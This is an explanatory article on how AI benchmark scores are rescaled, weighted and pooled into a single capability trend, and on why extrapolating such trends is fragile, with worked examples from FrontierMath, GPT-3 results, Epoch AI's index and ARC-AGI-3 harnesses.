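# Pooling AI benchmark results into one trend and extrapolating it

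## Why benchmark results are pooled

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for turning a model's answers into a numerical score. The tasks may be mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions on law or medicine, or software bugs to fix. The kind of score a benchmark uses is called its metric. The most common metric is accuracy, the share of tasks that a model gets right, though some benchmarks give partial credit and others measure how closely a model's text matches a reference text. Developers use these scores to compare a new model with its rivals, and researchers use them to track progress over the years. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025 and found 190 benchmarks in use.

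Pooling combines a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number, called a pooled score. The main reason to pool is to get a trend that covers many years of models and might support a guess about the next few years. A single benchmark can't provide this trend because it doesn't stay useful for long enough. Simply comparing scores across benchmarks can't provide it either, because different models were tested on different benchmarks.

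### How much one benchmark can show

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, is a good example of a benchmark with a short life. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the research organisation Epoch AI's page on the test, a model may reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. The model earns one point for a correct answer and none otherwise.

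When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, which is consistent with three correct answers on the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private. Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 all scored 0%. The problems were too hard for all three, and a far weaker model would also have scored 0%, so these scores don't show that the three were equally good at mathematics.

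Scores then climbed. Gemini 3 Pro reached 19%, and GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a new model with a self-reported score of 97.6%.

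Some of the rise in scores comes from changes to the benchmark and how it was run, rather than from better models. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch gave models ten times as much text to work with on each problem in November 2025, because they kept reaching the limit. In June 2026 it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another 7, so the scores of 88% and 97.6% are for a different set of problems from the earlier scores. Faulty problems lower the highest score a model can get. If all 19 of those problems were impossible to get right in their original form, the highest possible score on the original tier was 62%.

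OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has access to part of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 25% of the 28 private problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that it could not. If access had inflated the model's scores, it would have done better on the problems OpenAI could see. This is weak evidence because there are so few problems, and it does not bear directly on the later model.

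Tier 4 can measure little further progress. Two of its 43 remaining problems are public, so a score of 97.6% means 40 of the other 41 were solved, and the next model can gain one problem at most. Reaching this point took fourteen months. 量子位 recalls that Epoch AI once wrote, on its page of sample problems, that some of them might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

Epoch AI's plain-language account of its work on pooling divides a benchmark's range into three stretches. When a model is much too weak for the tasks, it scores about what random guessing would get, which is near 0% on most tests but 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. When the model is about as capable as the tasks are difficult, its score rises with its capability. When it is much too strong, its score stays at or near the ceiling. Scores separate better models from worse ones only in the middle stretch, and models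 now pass through it quickly.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near its ceiling that it no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure how common saturation is. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical error expected in that gap. A small ratio means that the leading models are practically tied. By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those older than five years, but the difference was not statistically significant.

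The figure of 29 depends heavily on one choice. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the error as if a test with *n* questions had only √*n*. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%. If all 10,000 questions count, the gap is four and a half times its expected error and the index, which runs from 0 to 1, is practically 0. If only 100 count, the gap is less than half its expected error and the index is 0.82, which is "high". Switching between these rules leaves the ranking of the 60 benchmarks largely unchanged, but fewer than one in five stay in the same category. The index also ignores how high the leading scores are. It would be high for five models bunched together at 30%, even though the benchmark may well separate better models when they appear. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough estimate,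 but even a much lower share would break up any long trend drawn from single benchmarks.

### A table with more gaps than entries

When a benchmark becomes saturated, the field moves on to a harder one. This leaves gaps in the record, because different models are tested on different benchmarks. Ho and colleagues assembled a table of 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which had room for 6,802 scores but contained only 1,324. More than four-fifths of the cells were empty, even after they had dropped every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The average model had scores on about seven of the 38 benchmarks.

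Some of the gaps are sensible, because giving a new test to an old model, or an old test to a new model, reveals little. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no developer-reported score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of school and university subjects, or on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It cautions that a developer may also leave out a result because the test is expensive or the score would be unflattering. Even OpenAI's own launch table for GPT-6 Astra, which compares it with five other models, has no score for Gemini 3.8 Flash on FrontierMath Tier 4 or for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of expert-level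 questions.

Simple averages are misleading because models have not all taken the same tests. Suppose one model has taken only old tests and averages 90%, while another has taken only new ones and averages 40%. The second may easily be the better model. To compare them, an analyst needs to know how much harder the new tests are, which can be estimated from other models that took some of both. Ho and colleagues' "Rosetta Stone" statistical model uses these overlaps, and Epoch AI's continuously updated Capabilities Index is based on it.

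### Compute, loss and the S-curve

Three terms describe how a language model comes to be good or bad before anyone gives it a benchmark. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that its developer used to train it. Loss is its average error in predicting the next piece of text. More exactly, it is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39; at one half the loss is 0.69, so lower is better. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to models that researchers have already trained, for how loss falls as compute, model size or the amount of training text grows. A common form is

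*L* = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−*a*),

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute, *E* is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and *A* and *a* are constants found by fitting. If *a* were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the part of the loss above the floor by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase would cut what remained by 11% again. Such regularity makes loss attractive to forecasters. But loss is an average over all sorts of text, and a forecast of loss does not by itself reveal which problems a model will be able to solve. For that one still needs benchmarks, and some curve that connects them to compute, loss or time.

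The usual choice of curve is the logistic curve, an S-shape that starts flat, rises steeply in the middle and flattens again near the top. Its formula is

σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

An *x* of −2 gives a score of 12%, 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%. Equal steps in *x* add less and less as the score nears 100%. The step from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, and the step from 1 to 2 adds 15. Ho and colleagues chose the logistic curve as a simple, smooth version of the three stretches of a benchmark's range, and they note that benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shape both as compute grows and as time passes. If the chance level is above zero or the ceiling is below 100%, the curve has to run between those limits instead.

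The logit is the inverse of the logistic function. It takes a score *p* between 0 and 1 and returns ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so that 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 88% becomes 2. If scores follow a logistic curve, their logits follow a straight line, which is much easier to fit and to extend. Near the ends of the scale, however, small changes in the score cause large changes in the logit. On the 41 private problems of Tier 4, going from 20 correct answers to 21 raises the logit by 0.10, whereas going from 39 to 40 raises it by 0.72, about seven times as much, and a perfect 41 has no finite logit. When a benchmark is nearly saturated, one lucky answer or one faulty answer key can therefore shift the line considerably.

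### From scores to forecasts

Turning benchmark results into a forecast takes several steps, each with its own assumptions. The analyst first converts the scores to a common metric, since 60% on a four-option test, where guessing earns 25%, is a worse result than 60% on a test where guessing earns nothing. The analyst then adjusts for test conditions, which are everything about a test except the model and the tasks, such as the prompt, the tools or the number of attempts. The tenfold increase in working text on Tier 4 was a change in test conditions. Combining the scores makes sense only after both adjustments. The analyst can average the scores or use a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each benchmark.

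The analyst then chooses a variable for the horizontal axis. Ho and colleagues plot their pooled scores against model release date and, for a different purpose, against training compute. Loss is a third possibility. The analyst fits a curve to the points and extends it past the last one. "Extrapolation" can mean three different things at this stage, and success at one does not guarantee success at another.

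To extrapolate to larger models, forecasters plot scores against compute or loss. They can then estimate roughly what a model would score if someone trained it with a hundred times as much compute by broadly the same methods, but not when that will happen. Lukas Finnveden made a forecast of this kind in 2020 from the results of GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. Such a forecast may be wrong if the curve bends beyond the range of the models tested, or may no longer apply if developers change their methods.

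A trend extended to later dates is easier to use but harder to justify. Scores rise from year to year because companies buy more compute and find better ways to use it, not because time passes. The trend continues only while these efforts together keep their pace. A shortage of chips or money could flatten it, and automated AI research could steepen it, but the fitted line contains no information about either.

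A high pooled score can also be used to predict how well today's models will do work that none of the pooled benchmarks contains. Such a prediction can be wrong even for a neighbouring subject. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős, for example, consists of open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must write a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, whereas on Tier 4 it need only give the right answer to a question that a mathematician has already settled. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, but 量子位 reports that it solved 2 of the 68 Erdős problems, or about 3%.

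## Converting scores to one metric and averaging them

A score of 40% is weak on a four-option test, where guessing averages 25%, but on the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 it may be most of what any model could get, because 43% of the problems contained errors.

To make two such results comparable, analysts usually set the chance level to 0 and the ceiling to 1:

rescaled score = (score − chance level) / (ceiling − chance level).

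The four-option test has a chance level of 0.25 and, if its answer key is correct, a ceiling of 1, so a score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20. The FrontierMath tiers have a chance level of 0 and a ceiling of 0.57, so the same score becomes 0.40 / 0.57 = 0.70. Epoch AI prepares the data for its Capabilities Index this way, according to its *Included benchmarks*. *Included benchmarks* also gives an error rate of 40% for the first version of Tier 4.

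### What guessing earns

The correction for guessing assumes that a model either knows the answer to a question or guesses blindly. Suppose a model knows the answers to 20% of the questions on a four-option test and guesses on the other 80%. It gets a quarter of those guesses right, which adds 20 percentage points and brings its score to 40%. Rescaling recovers the 20% that it knew. Few models fit this assumption exactly. A model that could always rule out two of the four options and guessed between the other two would score 50%, which rescales to 0.33, without being sure of a single answer. A rescaled score is therefore safer to read as a raw score adjusted for blind guessing than as the share of questions a model has mastered.

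The baseline to subtract from a score depends on how a model that knows nothing is assumed to answer. Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), which pooled OpenAI's published results for GPT-3 and seven smaller models, subtracts what a model would get by answering at random or by always giving the most common answer. These two baselines can differ a lot. If "yes" is the right answer to 62% of the questions on a yes-or-no test, a model that always answers "yes" scores 62%, while one that guesses at random averages 50%. A score of 70% becomes 0.21 with the first baseline and 0.40 with the second.

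Some models do worse than chance. On GPQA Diamond, a four-option test of graduate-level science, Epoch AI measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat and 13% for open-mistral-7b, averaged over repeated runs. Epoch AI attributes this to formatting, because a model gets no credit for a question unless it states its answer in the required form. The formula turns these results into −0.13 and −0.16, which a logistic curve between 0 and 1 cannot produce. The statistical model in Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore raises every rescaled score below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowers every score above 0.999 to 0.999. As a result, a model that fails to format its answers correctly is scored as if it knew almost no science.

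Rescaling also affects which models enter the index. Epoch AI requires at least four rescaled scores between 0.1 and 0.9 for each model. On a four-option test such as GPQA Diamond, that range corresponds to raw scores from 32.5% to 92.5%, so a score of 30% doesn't count towards the four, although it would on a test where guessing earns nothing. Once a model qualifies, the index includes all its scores, even those outside the range.

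An analyst can also leave the scores alone and change the curve. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab did so in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a variant of Epoch AI's index that includes human test-takers. If *c* is the chance level, a curve of this kind has the form

expected score = *c* + (1 − *c*) · σ(*x*),

where *x* stands for whatever combination of ability and difficulty the statistical model uses. On a four-option test the curve starts at 0.25. The group of humans that the variant labels "Skilled Generalist" got 22% on GPQA Diamond, and under this curve 22% is simply bad luck around the floor, with no negative number to tidy away.

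The two methods agree on average, because rescaling this curve gives the plain logistic one, but they handle chance variation differently. A score of 40% on a test of 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Dividing by 0.75 raises that error to 4.6 points. An analyst who rescales the score but not its standard error will overstate the precision of multiple-choice results.

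### How high a score can go

The chance level of a multiple-choice test is easy to calculate, but the ceiling has to be estimated or guessed. Finnveden faced this problem with BLEU, a translation metric that measures how many short runs of words a machine's translation shares with a reference translation. Since most sentences have several good translations, even an excellent translator falls well short of 100. Finnveden found no good data on the highest achievable score and "somewhat arbitrarily" chose 55. A BLEU score of 40 then becomes 0.73, whereas a maximum of 60 would make it 0.67.

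The choice of maximum matters more as scores rise. A BLEU score of 10 becomes 0.18 or 0.17, a negligible difference. A score of 50 becomes 0.91 or 0.83 (logits of 2.3 and 1.6), and a model at 0.83 is nearly twice as far from the maximum. Finnveden described his rescaling as quite rough and said its main effect was to correct the chance levels of the multiple-choice tests. That is a fair defence for comparing models with middling scores, but a weaker one for forecasting when models will get close to the maximum, because the guess determines where the maximum is.

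On other benchmarks with a published human score, Finnveden set the ceiling about 5% above that score. If people score 90%, the ceiling is about 95%, and a model that scores 85% gets a rescaled score of 0.89 on a test without guessing. The rule assumes that people come close to the best possible performance. This was plausible in 2020 for tests of reading and common sense. The assumption fails on GPQA Diamond, for which *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives 81.2% for human domain experts and 94.6% for the best model. A ceiling five points above the experts' score would give that model a rescaled score of about 1.14.

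Epoch AI sets the ceiling from known error rates instead of human scores, and dividing by that ceiling can change a result considerably. For example, GPT-5.2 Pro's 31% on the original Tier 4 becomes 52%. The division is exact only if models earn nothing on faulty problems. In that case, with the Tiers 1–3 ceiling of 0.57, a model that solves 70% of the sound problems scores 0.57 × 0.70 = 40%, and dividing by 0.57 recovers the 70%. But a model may make the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer key and earn a point for it, which makes its rescaled score too high.

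Error rates are also known only for benchmarks that somebody has audited. An unaudited benchmark with just as many errors keeps a ceiling of 100%, so a score of 40% on it counts as 0.40. In a statistical model, a missing ceiling can also distort the estimated difficulty of the test. If the best models all stop at 57% because the remaining answer keys are wrong, a curve that rises to 100% treats the other 43% as problems that are still too hard for them. For this reason, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, whose variant has floors but no ceilings, lists ceilings among its next steps.

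### Partial credit, win rates and Elo

Many benchmarks do not count right answers. For each benchmark they used, Ho and colleagues chose the metric most like an accuracy out of 100%. These metrics include average progress through a set of games, the mean mark for creative writing graded against a list of criteria, and the accuracy of the citations in a research report. All of them range from 0 to 1, but a score of 0.5 means something different in each. A model that gets halfway through every game has the same average progress as one that finishes half of the games and gets nowhere in the rest.

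Graders' marks are also harder to rescale, because graders may use much less than the full nominal range. Suppose they mark stories out of 10 but rarely give less than 5 or more than 9. A mark of 7 is 0.7 on the nominal scale, but only (7 − 5) / (9 − 5) = 0.5 on the range they use. The rescaling formula still works if the analyst finds the floor and ceiling in the data, though both may shift when better models arrive.

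A win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. If the opponent is fixed, such as an older model, the win rate behaves like an ordinary score and eventually saturates. A win rate against current rivals falls whenever they improve, even if the model itself stays the same.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, handle changing opponents by estimating every player's strength from all the results together. A player with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead 91%. The scale has no minimum or maximum, so the rescaling formula, which needs both, can't be applied. Epoch AI excludes Elo-style leaderboards such as WebDev Arena because its index requires scores between 0 and 1. An analyst could convert each rating into an expected win rate against a reference model, but this would lose the ratings' main advantage. Leads of 800 and 1,200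 points would become 99% and 99.9%, so two models far apart in strength would look almost the same.

Even before conversion, an Elo rating measures success in beating others. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example of a mathematics test on which someone's chance of outscoring a rival rises from 50% to 73% to 88%. Both increases are equal steps on the Elo scale, but not necessarily equal gains in mathematical ability.

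### Turning hours into a score

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, reports results in units of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no natural maximum.

A reply under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explained that the index did not use METR's benchmarks at launch but might add them later. METR Time Horizons is now one of the 59 benchmarks that Epoch AI lists. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the horizons come directly from METR, in minutes or hours. Epoch AI must convert them to numbers between 0 and 1 before fitting the index, but neither this page nor the index's pages on data and methodology gives the rule. The index's code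 is public, as Epoch AI's *Overview* notes, so the rule may be found there.

A one-hour time horizon could convert to very different scores, depending on the rule. The scale here runs from 0 at one minute to 1 at 16 hours, since METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. One hour scores 0.06 if the score rises in proportion to the horizon, and 0.60 if it rises in proportion to the logarithm of the horizon, so that every doubling counts equally. Raising the ceiling to 160 hours lowers the logarithmic score to 0.45. The proportional rule would put nearly all models before 2025 close to zero, while the logarithmic rules would spread them out.

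METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggests a better-founded rule, although it solves the opposite problem of computing time horizons from scores on benchmarks that other groups built. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR assumed that success falls off with task length about as steeply as it does, on average, in METR's original suite. It then looked for the horizon at which the predicted average score over the benchmark's tasks equalled the model's actual score. The reverse calculation would turn a horizon into an expected average score, always between 0 and 1, on a chosen set of tasks.

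METR warns that its method can produce large errors when the horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length, and recommends it only when more detailed results are lacking. The reverse calculation would have a milder version of this problem. Once a model's horizon is much longer than the longest task in the set, its expected score is close to 1, and doubling the horizon again hardly changes it. Time horizons would then saturate inside the index, even though one advantage of measuring in hours is that the scale has no upper limit.

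Including METR's horizons in the index also makes them less useful as a check on it. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates closely followed the logarithm of the horizons, and they used this to give the estimates a more concrete meaning. The comparison was informative because they hadn't used the horizons to produce the estimates. The present index does use them, so some of its agreement with them is built in, though one benchmark among 59 can't account for much of it.

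### Steady progress that looks like a jump

The choice of metric affects the shape of a trend as well as its height. Suppose that a task has *L* steps, that a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and that it earns a point only if every step is right. If errors at different steps are independent, then

score = *p*^*L*.

| Accuracy per step | Score on five-step tasks | Score on ten-step tasks |
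|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |

Accuracy per step rises by ten points from each row to the next. On the ten-step tasks, going from 50% to 70% per step adds less than three points to the score, while going from 70% to 90% adds 32 points. On a benchmark with 100 such tasks, a model with 50% accuracy per step would probably score zero, and so would a model with 60%. The analyst would therefore see no progress until well after it had begun.

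Arithmetic is likely to show this effect, because a sum is right only if every digit is right. Finnveden noticed in the GPT-3 data that performance on arithmetic and on unscrambling words did not improve at all among the smallest models, then improved very fast as models got larger. He thought this was mostly because the tasks are narrow, so once a model starts to learn the trick, it can apply it to nearly every question.

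Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and it appears abruptly in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attributed this pattern to the choice of metric. They had models of the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Performance stayed near zero and then rose sharply with model size when they counted only fully correct answers, but it improved gradually when they measured how many symbols would have to change to reach the right answer. Testing on more questions, which made very low success rates measurable, also showed that the small models were above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, one that gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit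 only for putting the highest probability on the right option.

Jason Wei, who did much to popularise the idea of emergent abilities, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that the strict metric is often the one that matters, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Du and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some benchmarks models stay at chance level until their loss falls below a certain value, even under metrics that give partial credit. Multiplying probabilities can produce a jump, but it does not explain every jump.

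Wei's objection is a good one against redefining success, but it has less force in forecasting. A forecaster who cares only about fully correct sums still gains from measuring *p*, because *p* changes early, while the score is still zero. The forecaster can extend the trend in *p* and then raise the result to the power *L*. However, published results rarely include *p*. In principle, one can recover it by taking the *L*th root of the score, so 35% on ten-step tasks gives 90% per step. But this estimate is unstable when scores are near zero. On a benchmark of 100 ten-step tasks, a single lucky success would move it from 0 to 63%. The root would also overstate the accuracy per step of a model that notices and repairs its own mistakes, because such a model scores higher than *p*^*L*.

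Multiple-choice scores can also be hard to predict, even though these tests have no steps to multiply. Ho and colleagues cite a later paper by Schaeffer and others, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025), which found that a benchmark's predictability depends on its metric. Whether a model picks the right option depends on the probabilities it gives to that option and to the wrong options listed with it. The probabilities of those wrong options may also rise as the model improves.

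### Choosing the weights

Once all the scores are on a scale from 0 to 1, the simplest way to pool them is to average them. If every benchmark has the same weight, a category of tasks counts for more when it is divided into more benchmarks. The GPT-3 results fall into 11 categories with about 4.5 benchmarks each on average, but arithmetic has 10, so it gets about 20% of the total weight. The average curve bends sharply upwards at the largest models because arithmetic scores start to rise quickly there.

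Finnveden averaged within each category first and then across categories, which cut the weight of arithmetic to one eleventh and made the upward bend much less sharp. In an invented example where arithmetic gains 40 points between two models and everything else gains 5, the plain average rises by about 12 points and the category average by about 8. Whether GPT-3 continued an existing trend or broke away from it therefore depends partly on how the benchmarks are weighted.

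Weighting by category also has odd effects, as Finnveden admits. SuperGLUE, a standard suite of eight benchmarks, is one category, and a single unusual test of analogies from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, is another. The analogy test therefore counts eight times as much as any one benchmark in SuperGLUE. The data can't determine the right weights, because they depend on what the pooled score is for. An analyst interested in office work, for example, would have little reason to give analogies and arithmetic the same weight as reading comprehension.

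More elaborate methods have the same problem. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight in their statistical model, even though the questions stayed the same. They use the average score on each benchmark because results for individual questions are often unavailable. MMLU has about 16,000 questions but supplies one score per model, the same as a much smaller test. They also think their selection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

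Epoch AI's current list contains both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and both OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0. FrontierMath appears four times, as two sets of tiers in two versions each. Epoch AI removes part of the duplication by using only the newer version when a model has scores on both, so FrontierMath contributes at most two scores per model, one for each set of tiers.

An average also hides the effect of saturated benchmarks, which slow its rise. Suppose a pooled score averages ten benchmarks and the best models have already reached the ceiling on five. A new model that gains 10 points on each of the other five raises the average by only 5 points. As more benchmarks saturate, the average rises more slowly, even if models keep improving at the same rate on the rest.

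### Changing the basket

The set of benchmarks behind a pooled score is called its basket, like the basket of goods behind a price index. Replacing a saturated test with a hard one lowers every model's average. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on one version of the Intelligence Index from the firm Artificial Analysis and 53 on a later version. A chart that joined the two scores would make the model appear to get worse. For the same reason, a new model that scores 58 on the later version may well be better than an older one that scored 60 on the earlier version.

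Statisticians who compile price indices splice old and new baskets at a point where they have data for both, and one can try the same with benchmarks. But if only one model has scores on both versions, more than one conversion rule will fit. Suppose it scores 61 on the old version and 53 on the new. One rule would subtract 8 points from old scores, and another would multiply them by 53/61, or about 87%. The two rules agree near 61, but they convert an old score of 30 to 22 and 26 respectively. A new version with harder tests may not follow either rule, since it may greatly lower the scores of middling models and barely change those that were already near zero. The safest course is to run all the models again on the new version, but old models become unavailable and the tests cost money.

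Ho and colleagues began with 38 benchmarks. The index that grew out of their work has 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and 59 according to the later data page. Epoch AI refits its statistical model to the whole table whenever new results come in, instead of splicing. This puts old and new AI models on one scale, but an AI model's value can change even when it has no new results. Epoch AI acknowledges this and expects such changes to be slight.

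### Four models and two tests

Missing results can ruin the averages even when an analyst has rescaled every score correctly, chosen sensible weights and kept the basket fixed. In an invented example, models A, B, C and D are released in that order and have true capabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. There are two tests, an easy one with difficulty 0 and a hard one with difficulty 3. A model's score is σ(capability − difficulty), the logistic curve introduced earlier, so it gets 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. The table has no hard-test score for A and no easy-test score for D.

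| Model | True capability | Easy test | Hard test | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | not taken | 50% |
| B | 1 | 73% | 12% | 42.5% |
| C | 2 | 88% | 27% | 57.5% |
| D | 3 | not taken | 50% | 50% |

Each new model is one unit more capable than the last, but the average score falls from A to B, rises for C, and falls again for D, the most capable model, which ties with A, the least capable. B beats A by 23 points on the only test both have taken, but A has the higher average because it was not run on the hard test.

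Rescaling cannot help here. Both tests have a chance level of 0 and a ceiling of 1, so the formula leaves every score unchanged. It corrects for guessing and faulty answer keys, but not for how hard the questions are. The distortion comes entirely from the two missing scores, not from the curve or the equal weights. If all four models had taken both tests, A would have scored 5% on the hard one and D 95% on the easy one, and the averages would have been 27.5, 42.5, 57.5 and 72.5, a steady rise. Real tables tend to be missing the same kinds of scores, those of weak models on hard tests and strong models on easy ones.

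Filling the gaps with zeros makes things worse. A and D then both average 25, which is nearly right for A but far too low for D, which would have scored 95% on the missing test. Dropping every model with a gap leaves only B and C, too few to show a reliable trend.

Another common method is to average win rates. For each test a model took, one calculates the share of the other models on that test that it beat, and then averages these shares. On the easy test, C beats both others, B beats one and A beats none. On the hard test, D beats both others, C beats one and B beats none. The mean win rates of A, B, C and D are 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, which puts the four in the right order. Win rates also avoid problems with floors, ceilings and units, since they use only the ranking on each test.

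Suppose a fifth model, E, has a capability of 4 and takes only the hard test, scoring 73%. D now beats two of its three rivals on that test, so its mean win rate falls from 1 to 0.67. C beats one of three on the hard test and still beats everyone on the easy one, so its mean win rate is also 0.67. C and D are now tied, although neither model has changed and D's score on the hard test is still nearly twice C's. A model's mean win rate depends on which other models took the same tests, and C benefits from having been compared with A and B on the easy test.

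Mean win rates are even less suitable for tracking progress over time. A model that comes first on every test it takes has a mean win rate of 1, regardless of its margin. D had a mean win rate of 1 until E was released, and E has the same score now. A chart of the best mean win rate at each date would stay flat at 1, however fast the models were improving.

The original table contains the information needed for the averages. B and C took both tests, and each scored 61 points lower on the hard one, but neither a plain average nor a mean win rate uses those two drops.

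## Allowing for differences in how models were tested

The drops that B and C showed on the hard test measure its extra difficulty only if the tester ran both tests the same way. If the tester had also allowed less thinking on the hard test, each drop would combine two effects, and the analyst could not separate them. Real tables contain many such mixtures because testers choose different test conditions.

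### Examples and wording in the prompt

A prompt can contain a few solved questions before the one the model has to answer. Testers call this few-shot prompting, or one-shot with a single example and zero-shot with none. The usual number of examples depends on the benchmark. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses five on MMLU, ten on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 25 on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The number also depends on the developer. Google, for example, published many of PaLM 2's results with only one example.

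Examples help some models more than others. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes an experiment on the retail part of τ-bench, in which a model handles requests from a shop's customers. Adding examples tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Each result is based on only 15 tasks, so a single task changes a score by almost 7 points, and the exact factor is unreliable.

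Even the default settings of the test software can affect a model's score. Popular programs for running GPQA Diamond word the prompt differently and use different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, one model's score ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. Rescaling the scores so that random guessing counts as zero gives a slightly wider range, from 65% to 73%.

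### Thinking budget and attempts

Many recent models reason in writing before they answer, and the tester can set how much. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* connects a model's scores at different reasoning levels with a line, which typically rises and then flattens. If one developer reports a score from the flat part of its model's line and another reports one from the rising part, comparing the two scores understates the second model's ability.

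The number of attempts matters too. If a task counts as solved when any of *k* independent attempts succeeds, a model that succeeds with probability *p* each time scores

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* at 50%, a model allowed four attempts at each task scores 94%, but only if every attempt is a coin toss. A model that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest also averages 50% on single attempts, but four attempts leave its score at 50%. An analyst who has only the average therefore cannot convert between single-attempt and four-attempt scores.

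Averaging over several attempts makes the measured score vary less without changing its expected value. When one Sonnet 4.6 test on τ-bench was repeated exactly, the score rose from 73% (11 tasks passed) to 87% (13 tasks passed).

### Tools and harness

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are an extreme example of how much scores can depend on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, scored by how few actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day in September 2026.

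The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the developer designed for the model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
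|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, the score depends heavily on reasoning effort, although oddly the model did better with none than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, all six scores are within about 3 points of each other. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

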